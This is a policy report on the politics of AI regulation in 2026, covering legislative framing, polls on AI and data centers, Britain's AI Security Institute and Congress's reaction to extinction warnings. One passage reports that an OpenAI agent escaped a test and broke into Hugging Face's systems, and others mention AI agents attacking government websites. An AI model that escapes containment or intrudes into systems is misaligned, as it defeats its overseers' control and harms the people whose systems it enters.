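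Enabling and investing made up 55.2% of the responses that speakers mentioned, regulation and restriction 21.8%, training 20.6% and compensation 2.3%. These are shares of mentions, not of speeches or speakers. They cover only the debate about work, which took up less than 1% of parliamentary speech even in 2026, so they leave out most of what legislators say about child safety or catastrophic risk.

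Some categories are less clear-cut than their names suggest. Copyright and the creative industries made up the largest group of regulatory mentions, at 36.1%. Of the threats that speakers described, 14.8% were about falling behind in the AI economy. A member who fears falling behind presumably wants more AI, but the speech is still coded as presenting AI as a threat.

Parties differed greatly in how they presented AI. In speeches with a clear view, radical-left parties presented AI as a threat to work roughly nine times in ten, while liberal, conservative, Christian democratic and radical-right parties presented it as an opportunity 80% to 86% of the time. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally often, but on balance preferred enabling AI to restricting it.

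Governing parties were also somewhat more likely than opposition parties to present AI as an opportunity and to favor investment, while opposition parties leaned toward presenting it as a threat and favoring regulation. This difference remained after Chueri and Törnberg controlled for the type of party, the country and the year, though it was smaller than the differences between types of party. They suggest that governments feel more pressure over economic performance and have national strategies to carry out. That fits the idea that governments fear blame for holding AI back, since voters hold them responsible for growth.

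But this association doesn't prove that holding office changes anyone's mind. Even within the same party family, parties that win power may already differ from those that don't, for example by being larger or closer to business. Ministers also have to present the government's AI strategy, while the opposition's job is to find fault with it, so the same politician could give both kinds of speech without changing her beliefs.

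Chueri and Törnberg say that they have not measured the effect of entering office. A better test would follow the same members across a change of government, such as Britain's in July 2024, much as Conconi and colleagues followed the same senators as their elections approached. That would still show only whether members spoke differently in office, not whether they believed what they said.

### Unemployment and state AI laws

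Legislators who worry about blame for lost jobs should be less willing to regulate AI when unemployment is high. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) covers 181 state AI bills from 2018 to August 2022, 27 of which became law. It estimates each state's chance of adopting an AI law in a given year, accounting for income, education, party control and other factors. States with higher unemployment were less likely to introduce AI bills and less likely to adopt AI laws. High inflation was also associated with less AI lawmaking.

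Parinandi and colleagues think that legislators held back because they feared blame for backing AI. Voters may see AI as a destroyer of jobs, so on this reading a legislator would rather not champion a bill on it while constituents are out of work. In an interview with Grossmann (2025), *Making AI policy*, Parinandi said that lawmakers "don't want to be blamed" for policies that the public might connect with lost jobs.

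Fear of blame for holding AI back could produce the same result. Many AI laws put duties on businesses, and in a slump legislators may hesitate to impose anything that an employer could cite as a reason to leave. Parinandi and colleagues similarly suggest that businesses may be less tolerant of new rules when inflation is high. High unemployment should reduce laws that promote AI if legislators mainly fear blame for backing it, and laws that restrict AI if they mainly fear blame for obstructing it.

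The study cannot separate these two explanations because its adoption figures combine both kinds of law. A Utah program that paired universities with companies counts the same as a Colorado law against discriminatory algorithms in insurance.

A second analysis did separate the two kinds of bills, using more than 1,700 votes from 32 roll calls. Across all the bills, higher unemployment was associated with more yes votes, the reverse of the pattern for adoption. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that legislators see the value of AI bills in bad times but wait for a recovery before passing them. However, bills that reach a final vote usually pass, so we can learn little from these votes about the bills that legislators dropped earlier.

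The pandemic, rather than fear of blame, may explain part of the pattern. Unemployment peaked in 2020, when many state legislatures cut their sessions short and had more urgent business than AI. Parinandi and colleagues allowed for a steady trend over time but not for one exceptional year. They measured inflation with a single national figure for each year, so their inflation result compares only a handful of years.

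The study's data all predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Parinandi told Grossmann that the study was already dated, that states had since competed hard to attract AI companies, and that Democrats had become more hesitant to regulate them. Parinandi gave the example of Josh Shapiro, who had talked of taking Pennsylvania out of its multistate electricity market so that the state could control the supply for data centers. The idea that politicians fear losing investment fits this account better than it fits the statistics, but the account is one scholar's impression.

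### Would voters give up the lead over China?

Politicians who invoke China assume that voters would punish them for a limit that let China win, but when pollsters have asked voters about the trade-off, most have chosen the limit. In April 2026 Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters, and Swartz reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if that could mean giving up the lead to China. More Republicans favored the rules than opposed them. The firm had found similar results in March 2025, when it asked about rules that would make American companies less competitive. In that earlier survey, however, a majority also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress.

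Question wording affects the size of the majority. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that promotes American competitiveness in technology, asked whether the government should keep safety and data security rules even if AI then developed more slowly. The question didn't mention China, and 80% said yes, while 9% preferred speed. The choice is easy because respondents can't picture anything they would lose if AI developed more slowly.

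In a 2024 poll by the conservative America's New Majority Project, 66% of Americans at first preferred policies that limit rapid AI development, and 19% preferred policies that allow it. Support for limits weakened when the pollsters raised the prospect of China becoming the world leader, but supporters of rapid development were still a minority.

Politico's poll of September 2026 found voters more divided. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports that 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but that they split over whether to accept slowing down and perhaps falling behind to reduce the risk. Slowing down requires a sacrifice, whereas "stricter rules" sounds like protection, and someone can want both careful audits and fast progress. This probably explains part of the difference from Change Research's result, but Politico also polled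 five months later, which may have contributed.

When polls don't make people choose between slowing AI and competing with China, politicians on both sides can cite the results. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,051 adults that September, most Americans wanted AI development to slow down, and most also said the United States must develop AI faster than China. A politician could satisfy both wishes only if China slowed down too. In an AP-NORC poll the same month, about eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same of competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

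Some of the polls come from groups with an interest in the answer. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters preferred binding safety standards however the pollsters framed the question, but the institute favors regulation. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a March 2026 survey paid for by a coalition of musicians, actors and writers. These results deserve less weight, though they agree with Gallup's results, and Gallup's partner had the opposite interest.

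None of these polls found a majority for speed over safety, and even the wording least favorable to limits produced a roughly even split. Many politicians still talk about China, partly because they do not all answer to the same voters. Goddard notes that Trump's supporters cared particularly about keeping the lead, and they dominate Republican primaries. Voters who tell pollsters they accept the risk of falling behind may also be much less forgiving if a Chinese system later disables part of the American power grid.

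### How Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute

British governments have felt the same two pressures, and their official language has changed. In November 2023, Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute's scientists test advanced models for dangerous abilities. On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that followed, renamed it the AI Security Institute.

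The UK government's official announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, states that the institute's new name reflects a focus on serious risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said that its work "won't change" and that the reform would help to "unleash AI and grow the economy." The same announcement included an agreement with the AI company Anthropic on using its technology in public services. Axios reported that Kyle also called AI a technology "we need to supercharge, not suppress" that week.

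Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the new name "brings us into line with public expectations of an organisation like the Institute." Ministers rarely come so close to giving a reputational reason, though Kyle cited no evidence of what the public expected. He also warned that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

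Other motives for Britain's shift away from AI safety are inferences. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, read the shift as part of a strategy of "falling into lockstep" with Trump. The timing supports this, since Vance had spoken in Paris days earlier and Britain, like the United States, had refused to sign the summit's declaration. Tech Brew (2025) left open whether Trump's cues influenced the shift.

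But Britain could not have been copying an American name, because the Trump administration renamed its own AI Safety Institute only later that year, replacing "Safety" with "Standards and Innovation." Carvao (2025) read that change as a turn toward speed and global competitiveness. The Labour government also had its own reasons to seek growth. Meyer thought the British institute no longer seemed to be studying the danger of AI escaping control, but that view is hard to reconcile with Kyle's letter. The institute did give up its work on bias, for which it had once invited grant applications, so Kyle's assurance that nothing would change was not quite right.

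The word "safety" gradually returned, although the institute kept its new name. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute announced a partnership with Microsoft to strengthen "frontier AI safety." By September the new Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham, had given AI safety minister Kanishka Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

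On November 30 Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026) contrasts him with Trump, who wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

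British policy changed less than the language did. Labour's promised AI law had still not appeared by September, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. That month more than 70 members of Parliament asked Burnham to support a bill to ban superintelligence, and the government declined (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

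At the Labour Party's annual conference, Narayan argued that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacks the data centers and its copyright law prevents companies from training such models. The minister therefore would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill," according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). John Buyers, a lawyer who specializes in AI, told Tech Policy Press that Narayan was overstating the law, because copyright owners can sue a developer but training a model is unlikely to be a crime.

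An international agreement suits a government that fears both kinds of blame. Burnham can warn of the danger without putting British companies under rules that their foreign competitors escape. But Burnham may also think, reasonably, that Britain can do little alone about systems that American and Chinese companies build. The change in language also came after AI agents attacked government websites in Australia, the United States and Canada, and after a cyberattack in November disrupted Britain's welfare department. Burnham said the November attack had used AI tools.

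British MPs have also questioned whether safety rules reduce growth. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it, and that recent incidents had damaged that trust. If the committee is right, a minister who imposes safety rules could in principle claim credit for the growth that follows. But few voters would trace a company's decision to adopt AI back to a safety law, while any company that leaves the country can blame the law.

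## What the public thinks about AI, and how much it affects votes

Voters can only reward or punish a politician over AI if they have opinions about it and act on them. Polls on the midterms of November 3, 2026 gave very different figures for how many did. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In a post-election poll by Cygnal, a Republican firm, 1% named AI as what drove their vote. Both figures can be accurate because the polls measured different things.

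### Direction, strength, salience and trust

The direction of public opinion is the side people take, and its strength is how firmly they take it. Salience is how much the issue affects their votes, and trust is which party they expect to handle it better. Few polls cover all four, and headlines usually report direction.

In a New York Times and Siena University poll of 1,503 likely voters in early September 2026, 61% opposed "the construction of data centers to support artificial intelligence" in the United States and 34% supported it, according to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026). But few voters treated data centers as a priority. On this issue, 42% trusted the Republicans more and 40% the Democrats, a surprisingly even split given that a Republican president was the best-known champion of data centers.

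If 1,000 voters divide as that sample did, 610 of them disagree with a candidate who backs construction and 340 agree, a deficit of 270. The remaining numbers are invented. If 30 of the 1,000 vote on this issue alone, 25 against data centers and 5 for them, the deficit is 20 votes. Opponents of data centers gain nothing by switching to a rival who would also build them, so if 10 of the 25 see no difference between the candidates on this issue, the deficit falls to 10 votes, or one percentage point.

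One point can decide a close race but would go unnoticed in a safe one. If someone proposes a data center nearby, the people who feel strongly are the most likely to start voting on the issue. If they include 250 of the opponents and 80 of the supporters, the deficit could grow to 170 votes.

### What people think of the technology

Americans are more negative than positive about AI. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% said it was developing "too fast," according to AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of October 2026, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. About two-thirds opposed building new data centers in the country, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, which carries ABC's report.

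The pessimists also feel more strongly. In the same poll, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% called it extremely good. People were less negative about AI's effect on their own lives, with 50% calling it good for them personally and 49% bad. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* describes a similar gap in an April 2026 survey of 1,001 registered voters. In that survey, 63% said AI hurt privacy and 13% said it helped, while 56% said it hurt job creation and 21% said it helped, but 43% said it made no difference to their own lives. American competitiveness was the only area where more voters said AI helped (38%) than hurt (32%).

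Polls conflict on which age group is most worried about AI. In an ABC poll, people under 30 were the most negative, with 65% calling AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those 40 and older. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters whether they were more excited about AI's growth or more concerned about its risks, and 73% of those 65 and over were more concerned, compared with 41% of those under 35. Both results may be right, since a 25-year-old can enjoy using AI and still think it is bad for society.

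Americans' general attitudes toward AI worsened between 2021 and 2023 and have changed less since. Pew Research Center has regularly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in August 2023, in a survey of 11,201 adults taken nine months after the release of ChatGPT. In June 2025, it was 50% among 5,023 adults. In surveys by Gallup and Bentley University, the share of Americans who said AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% a year later, as more people came to think it did equal amounts of each.

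Comparisons for 2026 are rougher because the polls' questions and samples differ. In November 2025, 37% of registered voters called AI a good thing for society, according to Fox News' *How do voters feel about AI?*. That is slightly below the 42% of adults in the ABC poll eleven months later. At most, the two polls show no collapse in opinion of AI during a year when its politics changed greatly.

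People in other countries also tend to favor regulating AI. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025 in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated their agreement that "AI requires regulation" on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was well above the midpoint in every country and highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States.

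Lundgren and Tallberg then asked respondents to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they put innovation or safety first, left enforcement to governments or companies, and applied nationally or internationally. Putting safety first made a proposal about 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen, roughly four times the effect of either other feature. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and too small to be statistically significant in China. British respondents also preferred international rules to national ones, which suits Andy Burnham's plan for a "Manchester Compact." Americans had no clear preference between the two.

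Researchers disagree about why some people want more regulation than others. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analyzed a 2023 survey of Americans and found that people who trusted the government more were more willing to slow or ban advanced AI, while those who trusted AI companies more were less willing. Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between support for regulation and trust in either, but they did not ask about bans, and agreeing that AI "requires regulation" commits a respondent to very little. In both studies, people who saw more risk wanted more regulation, so politicians can probably win more support for a safety law by talking about the danger than about the agency that would handle it.

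### How data centers became unpopular

Opinion moved faster on data centers than on AI itself. By August 2026 the public had gone from cautious optimism about data centers to a largely negative view of them, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). The polls below all asked whether people would oppose a data center in their own community.

| Date (2026) | Who answered | Opposed |
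|---|---|---|
| June | 4,531 adults (Reuters/Ipsos) | 57% |
| August | 1,000 adults (academic survey) | 65% |
| Late September | Voters (Quinnipiac) | Nearly three-quarters |
| November 3 | Midterm voters (NBC and CBS exit polls) | 76% |

The table somewhat overstates the trend because the first two polls covered all adults and the last two only voters. In the June poll, only 14% were willing to have a data center nearby, and more than a quarter were undecided (Reuters, 2026). Many of the undecided probably came to oppose one. About 77% of respondents already worried that AI would raise the price of electricity.

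By November, opposition to local data centers crossed party lines but was strongest among Democrats. In the CBS exit poll, 62% of Republicans, 78% of independents and 87% of Democrats opposed a local data center, according to *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026), which compares the year's polls with the results of 47 local ballot measures. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that majorities were opposed in every Senate battleground state.

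People object more to data centers the closer they are to home. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed one in their own town. Lundry found a similar pattern in the ballot measures, of which the side favoring restrictions won 46. That side averaged 81% when a measure asked whether residents wanted data centers and 79% when it concerned a particular project. The average fell to 51% when a measure only set up a procedure, such as a public vote on any large development.

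These results come from places where people had already organized a campaign, so they overstate the anger in an average town. They are still useful to politicians because national polls don't show how much stronger opposition can be to a specific site. A senator can support data center construction in a speech and upset relatively few people, while a county commissioner who approves a particular site faces the full opposition.

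### How sponsors and question wording change the result

In May 2026, a month before the Reuters poll, a survey of 1,000 registered voters had the opposite result, with 49% in favor of a data center in their community and 40% opposed. The questionnaire's wording explains the difference (Napolitan News Service, 2026). Before asking for an opinion, the pollsters told people that data centers power the high-speed internet behind remote work, telehealth, streaming and smartphones, but did not mention AI, electricity bills or water.

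In a survey by the Rainey Center, a policy organization, 29% of voters viewed data centers favorably and 48% unfavorably. The pollsters then read them a statement about how modern data centers recycle water, and the center describes the growing power of such "education" to shift opinion as its most important finding. People often move toward a position after hearing only the argument for it, but in a campaign they would also hear the reply. Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, was less successful in focus groups. He told participants that data centers support GPS and Netflix, and some answered that those already worked fine, according to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

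Pollsters can raise support for regulation in the same way. The AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, asked respondents to choose between pairs of policies. Mandatory safety standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%, and beat a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. The description of the standards mentioned preventing AI from creating biological weapons or escaping human control. The no-regulation option left all responsibility with users. Few people would choose that option, and few opponents of regulation would recognize it as their position.

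The choice of alternative mattered as much as the description. When the institute asked about banning a local data center that would operate under no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban, compared with 38% when the same data center came with mandatory safeguards. The institute concludes that voters object to the lack of rules rather than to data centers themselves. That may be too hopeful, since most voters in November opposed a local data center when nobody had described any rules to them, and it is unclear how many would believe a developer's promise of safeguards.

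The institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Even the lowest figure is a clear majority, and it agrees with polls from groups that have no stake in regulation. A legislator can therefore trust that most people favor oversight, but should not assume that 78% would still support a particular bill after its opponents began advertising against it.

Several other pollsters have a stake in the results. OpenAI paid for an October survey by the firm TrueDot that made data centers look unimportant to voters. Cygnal works in Republican politics, and Republicans had just lost an election in which many of their candidates were tied to the industry. Navigator Research, whose polls mostly serve Democrats and progressive groups, leans the other way. A stake in the answer affects which questions a pollster asks and which results reach the public, though it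 does not make a poll false. Agreement between pollsters with opposed interests is therefore better evidence than a large sample from either one.

### Did AI decide anyone's vote?

In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report the same figures as applying to data centers alone, but Lundry gives the item as "AI and data centers." The longer phrase also covers voters who were worried about jobs or about children using chatbots.

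Two other polls make Cygnal's 1% look less like a fluke. In May, 1% of respondents in Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026) chose AI from a list of issues, while 15% chose government corruption. Reason's *It Was a Data Center Election After All* (2026) reports that in October, 3% of voters told NBC's own pollsters that AI data centers were the most important issue facing the country.

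| Poll (2026) | What voters had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | Rate AI and data centers | 56% crucial or major |
| AP voter poll | Rate AI data centers | About 25% crucial |
| TrueDot, October | Pick the most important of 15 issues | 3% data centers |
| NBC, October | Pick the country's most important issue | 3% AI data centers |
| Cygnal, after the election | Say what drove their vote | 1% AI |

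A rating question lets voters call every issue important. In the NBC exit poll, 90% called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89% said so of the cost of living, 74% of the war in Iran, 73% of immigration enforcement and 56% of AI. These add up to 382%, so the average voter rated nearly four of the five issues that highly. A pick-one question allows only one answer. If every voter called data centers a major factor but ranked them just behind the cost of living, data centers would score 100% on a rating question and zero on a pick-one question.

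The same voters can call an issue important and still put others first. CBS News (2026) reported that about nine in ten voters in its exit poll called corruption a major factor. When asked to choose one issue from a list, they put the economy first and the state of democracy second.

In TrueDot's survey of 1,952 registered voters, the share who said candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote depended heavily on how the question was asked. The firm split its sample at random and asked one half how much those positions had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some." It asked the other half whether the positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. Of everyone in that half, 33% still said "a lot" or "some." People who are asked how much an issue mattered tend to assume that it did. OpenAI, which sponsored the survey, had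 an interest in the lower number, but that cannot explain the gap because the firm assigned people to the questions at random.

Reason argues that questions asking voters to pick one top issue understate the effect. Almost nobody would have named data centers in 2024, so 3% was a sharp rise. Voters' main complaint about data centers was the electricity bill, and a voter with that complaint might well choose "cost of living" from a pollster's list. TrueDot's figures partly support this, since higher electricity bills were the top worry about data centers, at 23%, ahead of harms from AI itself, at 15%. Lundry takes the same evidence to mean that voters were angry about affordability, and that data centers were a visible part of it that they could vote against. The two readings are close, but they differ on whether a candidate could have won those votes by talking about other costs, such as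 groceries.

In an August survey of 1,000 adults, 48% of those who opposed data centers planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House and 25% for the Republican. Opposition to data centers was still linked to voting intentions after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographic characteristics, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). This does not show that data centers changed anyone's vote, because voters who had turned against President Trump for other reasons may then have come to oppose the data centers he was praising.

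Pollsters can't establish how much AI affects votes by asking people whether a candidate's position on it would change their vote. In a Quinnipiac University poll, nearly three-quarters of voters said they would be more likely to support a candidate who favored stricter guardrails on AI, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). But many of them would have voted for that candidate anyway, and others would never vote for the candidate's party, whatever its position on AI. Showing people invented candidates whose positions on AI vary at random gives a better estimate.

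A campaign choosing what to advertise should rely mostly on the pick-one results. In those, 1% to 3% of respondents picked AI, too few for it to be a candidate's main message, though a candidate can use it to talk about bills or corruption. In TrueDot's poll, more respondents said their vote was affected by a feeling that "politicians aren't listening" (28%) than by the facilities themselves (23%).

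A legislator deciding how to vote on a bill should pay more attention to the ratings and to which way opinion leans. R. Douglas Arnold argued that members of Congress worry about inattentive voters as well as attentive ones, because an opponent can make the inattentive ones care. An issue that only 1% of voters cite is harmless when opinion is evenly divided, but dangerous when three-quarters of voters are already on one side, because an opponent can remind them of it without having to persuade them. Cygnal's own results point to this risk. Its *What Is a Populist?* (August 2026) listed data centers among the forces shaping the electorate. In its post-election poll, AI ranked last among the reasons for people's votes, but respondents still named AI companies and data centers, along with health insurers and drug companies, as industries on which Democrats should crack down.

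### What politicians know about their voters

Reputational incentives depend on what politicians believe their voters want, and those beliefs can be badly wrong. For *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron asked American state legislative candidates and officeholders in 2012 and 2014 to estimate how many people in their districts supported particular policies. They compared 3,765 politicians' answers on nine issues with estimates of actual opinion in each district. Politicians of both parties considerably overestimated how conservative their constituents were. Republicans made larger errors than Democrats, even among politicians from the same district.

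They suggest that politicians generalize from the people who contact them. In those years Republican citizens were especially likely to write or call, particularly to Republican legislators. Politicians who judged opinion by these letters and calls would have heard from an unrepresentative group and had no easy way to notice the bias.

AI was not among the nine issues, and it is hard to guess in which direction politicians would misjudge public opinion on it. Opponents of a data center pack public meetings, which could lead a county official to overestimate local anger. Members of Congress hear more from companies and their lobbyists. They also tend to know people like themselves, and Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety over innovation less strongly than everyone else. A legislator who judges public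 opinion by friends and donors could easily underestimate support for safety rules.

Better information about public opinion sometimes changes how politicians vote. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed New Mexico residents about a proposal for tax rebates, then sent a random half of the state's House members the results for their own districts. *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011) found that members who received the results were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. But politicians do not always want the information. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter offered 2,346 American legislators an online summary of opinion in their districts, and only 11% opened it. *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (2021) found that those who opened it were no better at estimating what their constituents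 thought. The New Mexico results concerned one bill about to come to a vote, which may be why members used them.

Most local officials have no polls. Politicians in competitive races usually commission their own, but few of these become public. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, saw the growing skepticism of Governors Greg Abbott and Josh Shapiro toward data centers as a sign of public resistance, but told Newsweek's audience that he had not seen their internal polling.

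Local officials' own views on AI are better documented, at least for the period around the release of ChatGPT. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in the spring of 2022 and 504 a year later. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. Officials also became more pessimistic about AI's effects over the rest of the century. They were almost evenly divided in 2022, but in 2023, 55% expected the effects to be negative and 22% expected them to be positive.

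Officials' views moved in the same direction as the public's and at about the same time. That doesn't show they were following voters, since officials read the same news as everyone else. Hatz and colleagues also asked officials only for their own opinions, not what they thought their constituents wanted.

About 57% of these officials thought they were unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52% said they did not feel well enough informed to make one. Developers have since brought such decisions to some local governments by seeking land for data centers. In February 2026, the city council in Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres for them. Residents gathered enough signatures to put all four rezonings on the November ballot, and about 80% of voters chose to overturn each one. The developer's deal had reportedly fallen apart months before the vote. The council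 may have misjudged its voters, or it may have known their views and thought the project worth the risk.

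## How press coverage and framing reach voters and legislators

Most voters will never read an AI bill, and few live near a data center, so they learn about both mainly from the news and from one another. Coverage can change how they judge a politician without changing what they believe about AI. Researchers explain this by distinguishing agenda setting and framing from persuasion.

Agenda setting is the influence of coverage on what people think about. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw introduced the term in a 1972 article, after finding that undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, ranked the issues of the 1968 election much as their news sources did. This match doesn't prove that coverage shaped voters' priorities, because editors also pick stories they expect readers to care about. Framing influences the standard people use to judge an issue by emphasizing one aspect of it. Persuasion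 uses arguments or evidence to change what people believe or which side they take.

Suppose a company wants to build a data center that would create 100 permanent jobs and add $4 to the average monthly electric bill. If the local paper keeps the project on its front page for a week, more residents will have it in mind when they vote, an effect called agenda setting. If the paper leads with the bill rather than the jobs, more residents will judge the council by the bill, an effect called framing, even if both versions of the story contain the same facts. Persuasion changes what readers believe, for example if the company convinces them that the increase will be $1 instead of $4.

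### The main frames for AI

| Frame | What the message puts first | What it tends to favor |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Whether China gets ahead | Investment, few limits at home |
| Jobs | Who loses work and who gains it | Worker protections or training, but also subsidies for new sites |
| Child safety | Chatbots that harm minors, fake sexual images | Age limits, lawsuits against companies |
| Bias and ethics | Unfair treatment by automated systems | Audits, disclosure |
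| Energy costs | Household electricity bills | Limits or charges on data centers |
| Extinction | Loss of control over advanced AI | Testing, pauses, bans |

Politicians can frame the same events differently. On September 14, 2026, after a week of warnings from inside the AI industry, the Democratic leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, called for slowing AI down to protect Americans' health and safety. The next day the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, rejected a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China," according to NEPM's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). Johnson also said that AI was serious and that companies should develop it safely, so the two leaders disagreed more about which risk mattered most than about whether AI was risky.

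Legislators find it easier to act on some frames than others. In January 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, generated sexual images of real people and of children on a large scale. The Senate responded by unanimously passing the DEFIANCE Act, which lets victims of such images sue (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The Senate had already passed a version in 2024, and the scandal revived the bill. The victims were identifiable, and no senator wanted to be seen opposing them.

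By contrast, September's extinction warnings produced many statements but no quick vote. Late that month, the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterms was a "relatively toothless" one on consumers' electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

### From a resignation to a speech in Congress

Those warnings began with a post by Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, and almost every step from that post to the reactions in Congress can be dated.

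Legislators were already paying some attention. On July 16 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, disclosed that an intruder had broken into its systems, and on July 21 OpenAI said the intruder was one of its own AI agents, which had escaped from a test. Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

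On Tuesday, September 8, Coxon announced his resignation on X and the Wall Street Journal broke the story. The post drew nearly 76 million views within hours, according to IBTimes Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. On Wednesday, Senator Ted Cruz said on *The View* that he had read the whole thread and found it "highly concerning." Lieu called the post "exhibit number 739" for passing his bill. Representative Lori Trahan said Congress should "get off the sidelines."

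On Thursday two parents approached Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, at his daughter's field hockey game and asked what was going on. Many people had sent him the Journal's article and asked what Congress was doing, according to *America’s great AI freakout has begun*, a later Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. The same day, someone "horrified to read today" about the warnings started an open letter to the Senate on Resistbot, *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!* It urged senators to cosponsor Bernie Sanders's bill and had 645 signatures when the page was saved, a tiny number compared with the post's audience. The activist site 5 Calls also asked people to phone Congress in *Demand Federal Regulation of AI*, which linked to news stories about the danger.

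Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that by Friday, September 11, dozens of members, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. That day, a group led by the California Democrat Sam Liccardo wrote to Johnson demanding that the House stay in session until it passed safeguards.

The first legislators responded to Coxon's post within a day because they had seen it themselves. Most letters from voters could not have arrived by then, so this was not the textbook sequence in which a story alarms voters, who then write to their representatives. These legislators were also the members with the most to gain from the post. Lieu and Trahan already had bills, and Cruz was helping to write one. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in a 1984 book that advocates keep solutions ready and wait for a problem that makes others listen. Coxon's post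 gave these members such a problem. Gottheimer's neighbors may have made him feel more urgency, but he had introduced AI bills before they spoke to him.

On September 12, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging slower AI development, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). On September 13, Johnson said on CNN that rushing to regulate in an emergency session would lose "the race to China," according to *Washington scrambles to meet calls for AI guardrails*, a CNBC report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva. The next day, President Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax."

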